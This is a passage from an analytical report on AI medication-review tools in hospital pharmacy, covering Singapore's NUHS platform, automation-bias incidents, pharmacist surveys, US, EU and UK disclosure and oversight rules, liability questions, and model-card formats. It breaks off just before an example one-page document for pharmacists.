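The National University Health System (NUHS), one of Singapore's three public healthcare clusters, announced a platform of four pharmacy AI tools on 28 July 2026. Admission MedRecon and Discharge MedRecon help with medication reconciliation, in which a pharmacist compares a patient's medication lists at admission or discharge. They search the records and flag changes between the lists. MedTriage identifies which patients need counselling in person and which could collect their medicines from a locker or have them delivered. MedVerify checks inpatient orders for dosing problems, contraindications and interactions.

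NUHS (2026) gives one example of MedVerify in use. A patient had orders for metoclopramide, which prevents vomiting, and olanzapine, an antipsychotic. Together, the two drugs can cause movement disorders. According to GovInsider's *Singapore's public healthcare cluster built four pharmacy AI tools in nine months*, the tool recommended rejecting the order and a pharmacist agreed. The advice was good, but the interaction is well known and an ordinary rule can also detect it.

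NUHS hopes to save up to 850 pharmacist hours a week and S$2 million a year once all four tools are in use. In the first phase, it expects MedTriage to save up to 94 hours a week. NUHS pharmacists spend about 350 hours a week on reconciliation, 190 on routine triage and counselling, and 310 on verifying inpatient orders, for a total of about 850. The target therefore equals all the time they now spend on these tasks.

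NUHS also says that every output is a recommendation and that pharmacists keep the final decision. That can't be fully true if MedVerify also saves them a lot of time, because deciding takes time. NUHS pharmacists review almost 6,600 orders a day, at roughly half a minute each. If they are to read MedVerify's output, look at the chart and sometimes disagree, they will still need most of that half-minute. To save much time, they would have to skip most of the orders that MedVerify does not highlight, as the Paris pharmacists do with low-scoring orders.

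A patient whom MedTriage wrongly directs to a locker might never meet the pharmacist who could have noticed the mistake. The project's director told GovInsider that pharmacists could still contact patients who choose delivery but need advice. To do this, pharmacists would first have to know which patients need advice.

The tools are also further from daily use than the launch suggested. GovInsider describes all four as validated proofs of concept and reports that only MedTriage has funding so far. NUHS said in August 2026 that it aims to introduce them gradually from the end of 2027. It has published validation figures and projected savings, but no results on medication errors or patient harm. Results from routine use won't be available until after the tools are introduced.

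NUHS reports accuracy of 88.0% for Admission MedRecon, 90.5% for Discharge MedRecon, about 95% for MedVerify and 100% for MedTriage. These validation figures are hard to interpret because NUHS does not say how many cases it tested or how the errors divided between false alarms and misses. For example, if 2% of orders contained a serious error, a tool that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. At 6,600 orders a day, 95% accuracy would mean about 330 wrong outputs, and it matters greatly whether these are unnecessary flags or missed interactions.

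Two tools already in use in Singapore have saved much less time. GovInsider's *Singapore's NUH is transforming medication counselling with the AI-powered MedBot* reports that MedBot, a counselling tool at one NUHS hospital, has saved 28 hours a month since July 2025. Staff used the other tool, for discharge prescriptions, 1,219 times in three months. *Integration of AI-powered Co-pilot Tools for Discharge Prescription Processing Efficiency* puts the average saving at 1.72 minutes per prescription, though some prescriptions took longer with the tool. The project reports no false positives or false negatives "after excluding atypical" cases, but one would expect most errors to occur in those cases. Both tools are smaller than the NUHS platform, so their results don't refute its forecast, but they are a better guide to what a single tool saves in its first year.

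### Incidents, and why so few reach the record

Detailed accounts of staff following wrong automated medication advice mostly concern older technology. In 2013, a 16-year-old patient at UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco received 38½ tablets of co-trimoxazole instead of one. Robert Wachter, a doctor there, reconstructed what happened in a book about computers in medicine.

The boy weighed just under 40 kg, so hospital policy required the doctor to order the antibiotic by weight. Her order came to 193 mg, but the tablets contained 160 mg, and the pharmacist asked her to enter it again as 160 mg. She typed 160 without noticing that the unit was still milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied this by the boy's weight, giving a dose of more than 6,000 mg. The doctor and then the pharmacist each overrode an overdose alert, and a robot packed the tablets. The nurse thought the dose was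 strange, but her barcode scanner confirmed that the tablets matched the order, and she gave them. The boy had a seizure and survived.

The scanner worked correctly, but it could check only whether the tablets matched the order. The nurse took its confirmation as evidence that the order itself was right. The nurse who trusted the dispensing cabinet and gave diltiazem instead of Dilantin made a similar mistake.

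Few comparable reports about AI advice exist, but this is only weak evidence that such incidents are rare, because several things keep them out of the record. Suppose software ranks the warfarin order from the first section as low risk, a pharmacist approves it after a glance, and the patient bleeds. The person who files the incident report will probably write "bleed on warfarin with interacting antibiotic". That person may not know that the order had a risk rank, and the hospital may not have kept a copy of what the pharmacist saw. An error caused by a missing alert is especially hard to recognise, because nothing appears on the screen to report.

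Some users do not know that AI is involved. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *PDA becomes latest pharmacy body to publish AI guidance* reports that the Pharmacists' Defence Association, a UK union, advises its members to find out where their workflow uses AI. Harm from commission errors is also easy to miss. If a pharmacist stops a useful drug because of a false alert and the patient gets worse, colleagues will tend to blame the disease.

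The reporting route may add to the problem. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Applications of AI in pharmacy practice* tells UK pharmacists to report safety incidents with health AI to the MHRA, the regulator of medicines and medical devices. A pharmacist who sees the event as an ordinary dispensing error has no obvious reason to do so. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) recently opened an investigation into ambient voice technology, which listens to consultations and drafts notes, according to its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). The results may shed some light on how AI-written text is checked, but they won't directly show how often staff follow wrong medication advice.

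### Too many overrides and too much acceptance

The UCSF case contained both errors. The doctor and pharmacist dismissed a correct warning, and the nurse accepted a misleading confirmation a few hours later. A single pharmacist can make both errors within a minute by clicking past an interaction alert on one order and approving the next because it carries no alert. Ignoring an alert and relying on the absence of one both save the pharmacist from opening the chart, and heavy workload encourages both.

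Reviewers examined 382 alerts from the Korean emergency department, of which doctors had overridden 200 and accepted 182. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the accepted alerts were irrelevant. Following an irrelevant alert may do no harm, but it can also deprive a patient of a suitable drug. The reviewers selected the cases, so these numbers do not give the department's true rates. They do show that frequent overriding had not made the doctors good at identifying the alerts worth following.

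Pharmacies should therefore be careful about treating a high override rate as evidence against automation bias. Pharmacists may override 90% of interaction alerts and still approve nearly every order that a predictive model ranks as low risk. The two habits can even strengthen each other. If staff complain about useless alerts, the hospital may raise the alert threshold or let a model suppress more alerts. Pharmacists will then see fewer alerts, trust them more and check unflagged orders less.

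### What pharmacists say about AI

Surveys measure attitudes and reported use. In March 2026, the Royal College of Pharmacy surveyed UK pharmacists and received 141 responses. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Nearly three-quarters of pharmacists concerned about use of AI in practice* (2026) reports that 104 respondents (74%) had some concern about AI tools and 69 (49%) felt positive about using them. At least 32 people must have given both answers, so the headline does not show that the profession rejects AI.

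Ninety respondents had used AI at work, mostly for administration and for writing educational material. Of these, 33 had used it to check interactions or contraindications and 32 in decision-support systems, which are small numbers for judging clinical use. Respondents chose whether to take part, and the College warns that the sample may over-represent people who are particularly interested in AI or worried about it. Of the respondents, 57% worked in hospitals and only three worked in community pharmacy, where most UK pharmacists would meet a product-verification tool.

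Drug Topics' *Pharmacist Trust in AI Varies by Age and Training* (2026) reports on a US survey of 99 licensed pharmacists, in which older pharmacists and those with more than 21 years' experience scored higher on general readiness to trust automated technology. The article suggests that decades of working with barcode scanners and alerts may have made them more willing to adopt AI. A survey at one point in time can't separate the effect of experience from differences between generations, or from the possibility that people who disliked the technology left the profession.

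The researchers also considered how earlier exposure and training might raise younger pharmacists' trust. Raising trust is a doubtful goal without evidence that younger pharmacists reject good advice. The survey did not measure either group's decisions, so the older pharmacists' higher trust scores could reflect sound judgement or a greater risk of missing errors.

In focus groups, the Sainte-Justine pharmacists expressed little trust in the model's predictions for individual orders but were happy to use them as a safeguard against missing an unusual order. The predictions were a poor safeguard, because they missed nearly three-quarters of the orders that the pharmacists themselves considered atypical. Nine of the 15 participants also preferred order predictions to the more accurate profile predictions, without knowing which performed better. A questionnaire would have recorded these pharmacists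 as sceptical, even though they were prepared to rely on the model where it was weakest.

The researchers found that weakness only by comparing thousands of orders with the predictions, which many hospitals may be unable to do. HCN's *ASHP Statement on Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacy*, a summary of a statement by the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, reports that 73% of health systems expect to need to validate AI tools but only 37% say they are ready. HCN gives neither the number of systems surveyed nor the response rate, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Local validation is still hard to avoid for models like the one at Sainte-Justine, which learned one hospital's habits and which its developers do not expect to work unchanged elsewhere.

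## Legal requirements on documentation, oversight and training

Before testing a tool on its own patients, a hospital needs facts that only the developer has, such as whose records were used to train the tool and how well it worked elsewhere. Laws can require the developer to supply those facts and the employer to train its staff, and they can also leave the pharmacist accountable for the result. The table shows who has these duties in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom at the end of 2026.

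| Instrument | Status | Developer | Employer | Individual pharmacist or nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US source attributes (HTI-1) | Law for certified software until 28 December 2026 | Must supply information about its tools | No duty to read it | None |
| US Affordable Care Act, Section 1557 | Law | None as a supplier | Must try to identify tools that use race, sex, age and similar data | None as an employee |
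| US FDA guidance on decision support | Guidance on a binding statute | Learns when its software counts as a medical device | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Law since February 2025, reopened in the 2026 Omnibus | Must see to its staff's AI literacy | The same | None as an employee |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law, but not yet applicable | Must supply instructions and design for human oversight | None | None |
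| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Law, but not yet applicable | None | Must assign trained people to oversee the system | None as an employee |
| UK National Commission | Recommendations that the government has accepted | None yet | None yet | None yet |

### The American source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification programme for health-record software. In December 2023, HHS announced a rule, HTI-1, with what it called first-of-its-kind transparency requirements for algorithms (HHS, 2023). The rule covered predictive tools and evidence-based tools, which apply published evidence or guidelines.

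Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and clinicians need certified software to earn full Medicare payments, so developers that sell to them effectively need certification. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified record system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Community pharmacies are not part of those payment programmes, so the rule put little pressure on the suppliers of their dispensing systems.

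HTI-1 used the term "source attributes" for the required items of information. An evidence-based tool had 13, covering its developer, funding, supporting citation and dates, and whether it used any of nine kinds of patient data, such as race, sex or date of birth. A predictive tool had 31, in nine categories. The examples below are for a hypothetical model that predicts bleeding.

| Category | What the developer had to describe | Invented example |
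|---|---|---|
| Details and output | Who made and funded the tool, and what its output is | Probability of a major bleed within 30 days |
| Purpose | Intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision | Informs pharmacists' review of adults on anticoagulants |
| Cautioned uses | Known risks and limits, and uses the developer warns against | Not for children or patients on dialysis |
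| Development and inputs | Whose data trained the model, which patient characteristics it uses, and how well the data fit the intended setting | Two university hospitals; uses age and sex |
| Fairness in development | How the developer looked for bias and reduced it | Compared error rates for women and men |
| External validation | Who tested the model on data from elsewhere, and how | A third hospital's own analysts |
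| Measured performance | Results in the original and outside data, and any studies of patient outcomes | Positive predictive value 16% at the first two hospitals, 9% at the third |
| Maintenance | How, and how often, somebody checks that the model still works, including on local data | Every three months |
| Updates | How often the developer revises the model or corrects its faults | Yearly, or sooner after a fault |

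The cautioned uses and the results from outside hospitals would probably be the most useful entries for a pharmacist. Staff at the lower-risk clinic in the earlier calculation could not tell from the screen that their flags were less reliable, but a buyer who saw 16% at one site and 9% at another would know to ask why.

The rule had gaps in the same places. If a developer had no external validation, or no results from outside or local data, the software could list that information as unavailable. Developers had to fill in the attributes only for tools they supplied as part of their own product. For a model bought from another company, the certified software only had to give the hospital somewhere to record the information. The attributes also did not have to appear beside a recommendation. A pharmacist might have to follow a link to find them, and might not have access to the page.

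HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied and to keep the documentation up to date. All these duties applied only to developers, so the rule did not require hospitals or their pharmacists to read the documentation.

### What HTI-5 removes

In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the source attributes, and it published its final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. From 28 December, certified software no longer has to support source attributes or let users see and edit them. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the rule also ends the risk-management requirements and the developer's duty to maintain them. The change covers both evidence-based and predictive tools.

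ONC finalised its proposal on the source attributes as written, but gave way to its critics on much else. It had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but removed 14, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. It kept all the privacy and security criteria.

ONC kept a separate criterion for drug–drug and drug–allergy checks when someone enters an order, so the warfarin alert in the earlier example does not depend on the removed text. Certified software must also still let users give feedback on evidence-based tools, such as an alert based on a visible rule, but this requirement doesn't cover predictive tools, such as a risk score.

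Developers may still publish the information voluntarily, but hospitals that want a guarantee will have to require it in their contracts. Legal 500 advises providers to review their software agreements for this reason. Large hospital groups can probably insist on such a clause, but a small rural hospital buying a standard product has much less leverage.

### The government's reasons

ONC first gave a political reason for its proposal, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 29 December 2025. When ONC adopted HTI-1, it had cited President Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and told agencies to review the rules made under it. ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the source attributes more than six months before Biden's order, but said the two had similar aims.

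ONC then argued that clinicians did not use the information. Developers had reported that most clinical users lack the time or technical background for it. ONC also said it had no publicly available evidence "that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator has accessed, recorded, or modified" a source attribute since certified products with them began reaching users at the start of 2025. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals and professionals choose or use a tool.

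The first part of that argument is plausible, since a pharmacist who spends half a minute on an order is not going to read 31 entries about a model, but the evidence for it is weak. ONC cites a letter from the record-software developers' trade association, whose members bore the cost of the requirement. The letter is dated April 2025, when the first products had been in use for less than four months. A lack of public evidence shows little either way, because hospitals seldom publish records of which pages their staff have opened.

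ONC's argument also applies less well to purchasing than to bedside use. A hospital committee could decide against buying a model after reading its sensitivity once, and pharmacists would benefit without seeing the documentation themselves. ONC did mention administrators, and said it knew of no hospital that had removed a deficient algorithm because of the rule, but a year is a short time for a hospital to do so and for someone to report it.

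When ONC issued HTI-1, it estimated that hospitals would choose more accurate tools if they could compare them, and that better sepsis prediction alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. Sepsis was a sensible example, given how poorly the Epic model described earlier had performed. ONC now also said it understood that these benefits were "not being realized". It cited no new measurements, only a lack of research showing an improvement.

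Developers also complained that certified companies carried duties that other firms selling similar AI did not. ONC accepted the complaint and acknowledged that its powers do not reach the other firms. The complaint is fair on competition grounds, and the gap also matters for safety, because a hospital could avoid the documentation by buying from an uncertified supplier. Extending the duty to those suppliers would address both problems, but ONC could not do that alone.

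Finally, ONC argued that the requirements were holding back innovation. It had heard this from developers, but the proposal gives no example of a product that the rule delayed or prevented.

### The objections

ONC received more than 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged. Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

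Hospitals are unlikely to get lower prices in return. ONC estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save more than $1.5 billion in regulatory costs, but it assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology rather than cut prices. If fifty hospitals each have to ask the same developer the same questions, the total work may well increase.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answered ONC point by point in a letter published by the California Department of Justice (2026). He had been asking hospitals about their algorithms since August 2022. Many told him they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally had little insight into how vendors built their models, and said important information was often proprietary. Some had removed race from the data, but none of those reported checking whether that had reduced bias.

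Bonta also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. He argued that if some providers find the documents hard to use, ONC should improve them instead of abolishing them. He added that an executive order does not excuse an agency from giving adequate reasons of its own.

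His evidence shows demand for information more clearly than it shows that the source attributes helped. His inquiry began more than two years before certified products carried them, so at least some of the hospitals' complaints are about working without them. Nearly anyone surveyed would say that transparency matters, so such answers are weak evidence of a benefit. The letter gives no example of a hospital that rejected or restricted a tool after reading an entry, which is the evidence ONC said was missing. Neither side could show what effect the source attributes had, and ONC removed them before anyone had properly studied the question.

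The letter's best-known case suggests how an entry might help. In 2019, researchers reported in *Science* that a widely used algorithm was much less likely to recommend Black patients for extra care than equally ill White patients. The algorithm used predicted healthcare costs as a measure of need, but Black patients had lower costs because they had less access to care. Listing the model's inputs might not have exposed the problem, but plainly describing its output as "expected cost" could have prompted someone to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

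Bonta's most practical objection concerns Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programmes. It still requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. HTI-1 made certified developers disclose several of those inputs. From 28 December, the hospital no longer has a legal right to some of the information it needs to meet its Section 1557 duty. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

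### The FDA's four criteria

Developers have another reason to explain their software, which HTI-5 does not affect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one. Under a 2016 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, decision support falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or a monitoring instrument.
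2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

A program that assesses wounds from photographs, like the one in the German experiment, would fail the first criterion. A chatbot that gives treatment advice directly to patients would fail the third. An interaction alert that shows both drugs, the reason for the warning and a reference could meet all four.

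The criteria are law, but the FDA's guidance on them, revised in January 2026, is not binding. Developers follow it closely because it shows how the agency interprets the statute. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain the intended use, users and patients, and the data the software needs. It also recommends a plain-language account of how the software reaches its recommendations, including the data it relies on and the results of any validation. The user should be able to see which patient information the software used for a recommendation and whether any was missing.

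Much of this overlaps with the source attributes, so a developer who wants to stay outside device regulation still has good reason to disclose it after December. The last item goes further because it concerns the individual patient. For example, a pharmacist who can see that the software had no recent kidney result, which none of the 31 source attributes would show, knows what to check.

The fourth criterion concerns what a professional *can* review, but the experiments suggest that many will not review it. The students in Lyell's study usually missed the unsafe medicine when the alerts were wrong, even though they had a drug reference available. Software might therefore meet the criterion and still mislead most of its users.

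The 2022 version of the guidance dealt with this problem more directly. In it, the FDA described automation bias and reasoned that people are more likely to over-rely on a single answer than on a list of options. The agency also treated urgency as a risk, because someone in a hurry has no time to look at other information. Partly for these reasons, it held that software giving one specific treatment instruction did not meet the third criterion and was a device.

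In the 2026 version, the FDA relaxed its position on single recommendations. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. This policy, called enforcement discretion, does not change the statute, and the FDA can withdraw it without an act of Congress.

The change is sensible in that, if a patient's kidney function leaves only one suitable dose, listing two unsuitable ones as well would be pointless and might cause errors. But the developer decides, at least at first, whether only one option is appropriate, and has to do so without knowing the individual patient. In the potassium case from the first section, the standard maximum dose would have looked like the only safe one to anybody who didn't know that the child was losing potassium. None of the experiments with pharmacists compared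 a single recommendation with a list, so the size of the added risk is unknown.

State pharmacy law, professional standards and ordinary negligence law govern how a hospital must supervise its pharmacists and how a pharmacist must review an order. Neither the statute nor the guidance specifies these duties.

### The EU AI Act in a hospital pharmacy

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it at work. When a hospital buys an order-screening system, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that builds its own model and puts it into service can be both. An employed pharmacist is neither, though one who owns a pharmacy and buys the software for it may be the deployer.

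The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which under the 2024 text include AI medical devices that need an independent conformity assessment before sale. That group includes most software that counts as a medical device and informs decisions about a patient's treatment, but not a program that only drafts the pharmacy's rota or rewrites a leaflet.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make the output clear enough for deployers to interpret and use properly, and to supply instructions. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it may be unsafe, the human oversight it needs and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of patients. The United States is abandoning similar requirements, but those are tied to voluntary certification, while the European duty depends on the product's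 risk.

**Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness is probably the least useful of these, since Lyell's students had been warned about false alerts and usually followed them anyway. Making the advice easier to check is likely to do more good than adding a warning about over-reliance.

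Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, is the most important article for hospital managers to read. The deployer must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and suspend it if it appears dangerous. It must also report serious incidents to the provider and inform staff before introducing a high-risk system at work.

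The word "support" could matter a great deal. A pharmacist who has completed a course but has only thirty seconds for each order may be competent to overrule the software but unable to do so. The same goes for a nurse who needs a doctor's approval before departing from a risk score. The Act sets no minimum time for a review, so courts and regulators would have to decide how much support is enough.

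Deployers must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If a patient bled after the system ranked an order as low risk, the hospital could look up that rank in the logs. How useful the logs are depends on what the developer designed the system to record.

Since February 2025, Article 4 has required providers and deployers of AI systems at every risk level to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have enough AI literacy. They must take account of what staff already know and the setting in which they use the system. A pharmacy could therefore reasonably teach its dispensary assistants something different from what it teaches the pharmacist who approves orders. The Article does not prescribe a course, test or certificate.

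In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing employers' general duty under Article 4 with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. The proposal was part of the Omnibus, a package of amendments that became law in 2026. Under the Commission's version, Article 26 would still require training for those who oversee high-risk systems. Employers should check the amended wording of Article 4 before relying on the 2024 text or guides to it.

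The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists by purpose, including triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A hospital pharmacy can ask its supplier for the information listed in Article 13, but can't yet demand it under the Act. European medical-device law already requires manufacturers to supply instructions for use, though without the Act's specific provisions on AI.

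### The British recommendations

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In 2025, the MHRA set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare. The Commission made 44 recommendations in September 2026, and the government accepted them in October. The recommendations cover what users should know about a system, how to divide responsibility for it and how to train staff, among other matters.

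Acceptance of the recommendations is a political commitment. It does not give pharmacists a right to see a developer's validation results or place a new duty on employers to provide training. Creating either would require legislation, new regulatory requirements or a change to NHS contracts. Until then, the recommendations are best read as a guide to what may become compulsory.

Medical-device regulations already bind manufacturers. In England, two NHS safety standards also require the maker of health software and the organisation that installs it to separately assess its clinical risks and keep a record of the hazards. A hospital pharmacist can ask to see that record, which might show, for example, whether anyone considered what happens when staff stop reading unflagged orders. Pharmacists answer to the General Pharmaceutical Council, whose standards require them to exercise professional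 judgement whatever software they use.

### When the pharmacist follows wrong advice

The Pharmacists' Defence Association, a UK union, warns that its members could become "liability sinks". A liability sink is a professional who is blamed for a system's error because they approved the result, even though they did not choose the system and could not inspect it. If the developer describes its product as advisory and the hospital's policy leaves the final decision to the pharmacist, every wrong output formally becomes the pharmacist's mistake.

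The case for keeping a professional answerable is also strong. The patient needs someone with a duty to ask whether the drug makes sense, and a pharmacist who could always blame the software would have less reason to check it. Professional responsibility also gives pharmacists grounds to refuse a tool they consider unsafe. If the law moved all responsibility to developers, hospitals might reasonably conclude that the pharmacist's review was no longer worth paying for.

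A pharmacist can be answerable for a mistake without having to pay compensation. In the UK, an employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so an injured patient would usually claim against the hospital or pharmacy company. The employer may then have a claim against the supplier, depending on the contract. The professional regulator can still investigate the pharmacist personally, and a locum or pharmacy owner may be more exposed than an employee. The union's warning therefore applies most to pharmacists' careers and reputations.

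A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each party could have known and done. Suppose the software shows an alert for warfarin and co-trimoxazole and gives the reason, but the pharmacist dismisses it without opening the chart. The pharmacist had the information and the training to use it, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible unless the employer left them no time. Now suppose a model ranked the order as low risk and suppressed the alert. The pharmacist could not see the warning, the reason for its removal or the model's error rate. The developer knew, or should have known, how often the model missed such cases, and the hospital chose the threshold for suppressing alerts.

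Many real cases will fall between these two, because the pharmacist could have found the interaction by checking every order from scratch. The hospital's lawyer would probably point that out, but if the hospital bought the software so that pharmacists would not do this, it should have difficulty arguing afterwards that they ought to have. The Singapore platform could easily lead to such a dispute, given its large planned savings and its promise that pharmacists keep the final decision.

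Employers could reduce the problem without waiting for new laws by stating in writing which orders a pharmacist must review in full and which the software may release. Pharmacists would then know what they were accountable for, and employers would have to admit which checks they had dropped. Employers would also need to keep a record of what the software displayed, since a pharmacist accused of ignoring a warning may otherwise be unable to prove that none appeared.

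## What a usable document contains, and whether it changes decisions

When the US requirement for source attributes ends on 28 December, hospitals there will depend mostly on documents that developers write voluntarily. Formats for such documents have existed since 2019, and the parts a pharmacist needs would fit on one page. There is much less evidence that having that page helps pharmacists or nurses make better decisions.

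### Model cards and Model Facts labels

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It is a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes what the model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people.

A team at Duke University designed a version of such a document for hospitals after a planning discussion about a model it had built. The model predicts at admission whether a patient will die in hospital, so that staff can discuss palliative care early with those at high risk. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) recount in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* that someone asked whether the model could also help decide who needed intensive care. This use carried a danger that was not obvious at first. Very ill patients who receive life-saving treatment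 often survive, so a model trained on past deaths may rate similar patients as low risk. An earlier pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die because the hospital had sent them straight to intensive care.

The same thing could easily happen in a pharmacy. Suppose heparin orders on one ward rarely need correcting because a specialist pharmacist helps write them. A model trained on corrections will rate that ward's heparin orders as low risk. A manager using the scores to decide which wards could do without a pharmacist might choose that ward first.

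*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* includes a one-page fact sheet in which the Duke team warns against using its model to prioritise intensive-care admissions or limit care. Sendak and colleagues then published a general format, the Model Facts label, which covers the model's name, location and version, a summary, how the model calculates its score, its measured performance, directions for use, and warnings. Their example, for a sepsis model, warns staff not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis and not to let it assign treatment automatically.

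Sendak and colleagues argue that the area under the curve, the usual summary of a model's performance, gives no practical guidance to someone responding to an alert. They want the label to show results from the local population instead, much as hospitals choose antibiotics using local resistance data. They also wrote that the label needed rigorous testing and was not ready for immediate adoption. Less than four years later, the US government issued HTI-1, the rule that created the source attributes. The rule cited the label several times, according to *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, from DIHI, the Duke institute behind the label. DIHI has since added fields to cover the 31 attributes for predictive tools.

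Documentation for language models needs some extra entries. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) proposes a card on which developers state the user's role, when the output appears in the user's work, and what oversight they expect, such as a double-check or a sign-off. For an AI-generated chart summary, an instruction to compare every listed drug with the chart would probably help a pharmacist more than an overall accuracy score.

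### The Coalition for Health AI's card

The best-developed current format in the United States comes from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). The table describes its published draft (CHAI, 2024).

| Part of the card | What the developer fills in |
|---|---|
| Heading | Name, developer, contact for reporting problems, release stage and date, version, countries where it is available, regulatory approval, summary, keywords |
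| Uses and directions | Intended use and workflow, including whether the tool informs, augments or replaces clinical management; intended users; how to use it; target patients; settings and uses to avoid |
| Warnings | Known risks and limits; known biases or ethical concerns; level of clinical risk |
| System facts | Output; type of model; any underlying general-purpose model; source and type of input data; data used in development; steps taken against bias; maintenance; security; features that help users understand or question the output |
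| Transparency information | Who paid for the technical work; other companies involved; people consulted during design |
| Key metrics | Separate results for usefulness, fairness and safety, each with its goal, interpretation, type of test, test data and validation method |
| Resources | Evaluations, clinical trials, publications, reimbursement, whether to inform patients or ask their consent |

The type of test is easy to overlook, but it affects how much weight a result deserves. An internal test uses patients from the same population as the training data, an external test uses a different population, and a local test uses data from the healthcare system or institution where the tool will be used. A pharmacist at a small hospital should give an internal result from a university hospital much less weight than a local one.

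CHAI recommends a new card when the directions for use change, someone discovers a new risk, the metrics change significantly or the developer restructures the model. It also advises users to ask for an updated card every year. Developers can now complete the card online in a public registry, although CHAI's *Applied Model Card* still calls the card a draft. CHAI (2026) reports that HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, uses the card in a guide to AI transparency. The guide is meant to help people and record systems identify when AI has influenced health data and which model was involved.

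The draft includes a completed card for Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage, which flags suspected bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. CHAI offers the card as an illustration, not an endorsement. Nearly every field has an entry, but the card could still mislead a reader.

The card gives a sensitivity of 96.15% and a specificity of 94.83% on 220 scans. This means the software found 100 of 104 bleeds and raised six false alarms on the other 116 scans. Nearly half the test scans showed a bleed. In a hospital where one scan in 20 shows a bleed, only about half of the flags would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity. The card mentions positive predictive value but gives no figure for it.

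The card lists "None" under known biases. Aidoc found no significant differences by age, sex or location, but with only four missed bleeds, the test could hardly have detected a difference. The patients' race was unavailable. The card also describes missed bleeds as reducing the radiologist's efficiency, but doesn't mention that a patient whose scan isn't flagged may wait longer while the radiologist reads the flagged scans.

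### What developers leave out

Many developers disclose far less than Aidoc does on that card. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) combined 15 reporting guidelines into a list of 220 items and checked the documentation of 12 models that one vendor had deployed. The median model's documentation covered 39% of the items. No user needs all 220, and the vendor supplied most of the commonly requested ones. The gaps in external validation and fairness are more serious than the low overall figure, because they leave a hospital unable to tell whether a model will work on its own patients.

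*A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products, mostly for reading images. The best product scored 60.9% and the worst 6.4%. All 14 developers described the input and output, but only five said where the training data came from and only three said when it was collected. If the documentation for an order-screening model also omitted the collection dates, a pharmacist couldn't tell from it whether the model's training data included a drug that came into use last year.

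Summaries of devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration have similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% of summaries gave no demographic details of the patients in the test and 91.3% reported no assessment of bias. For the 168 devices authorised in 2024, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of summaries reported race or ethnicity and fewer than a fifth gave complete sensitivity and specificity figures.

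These two audits examined public documents, and developers may disclose more to the regulator or to a hospital that asks before signing a contract. Radiology also dominates the list of devices. The audits therefore can't show how much a pharmacy supplier would disclose if asked, but they suggest that a hospital shouldn't expect to find the answers on a website.

### A one-page document for pharmacists

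The example below is for an invented model that flags unusual medication orders at an invented hospital. The first two columns would make up the page, and the third gives the decision each entry informs.

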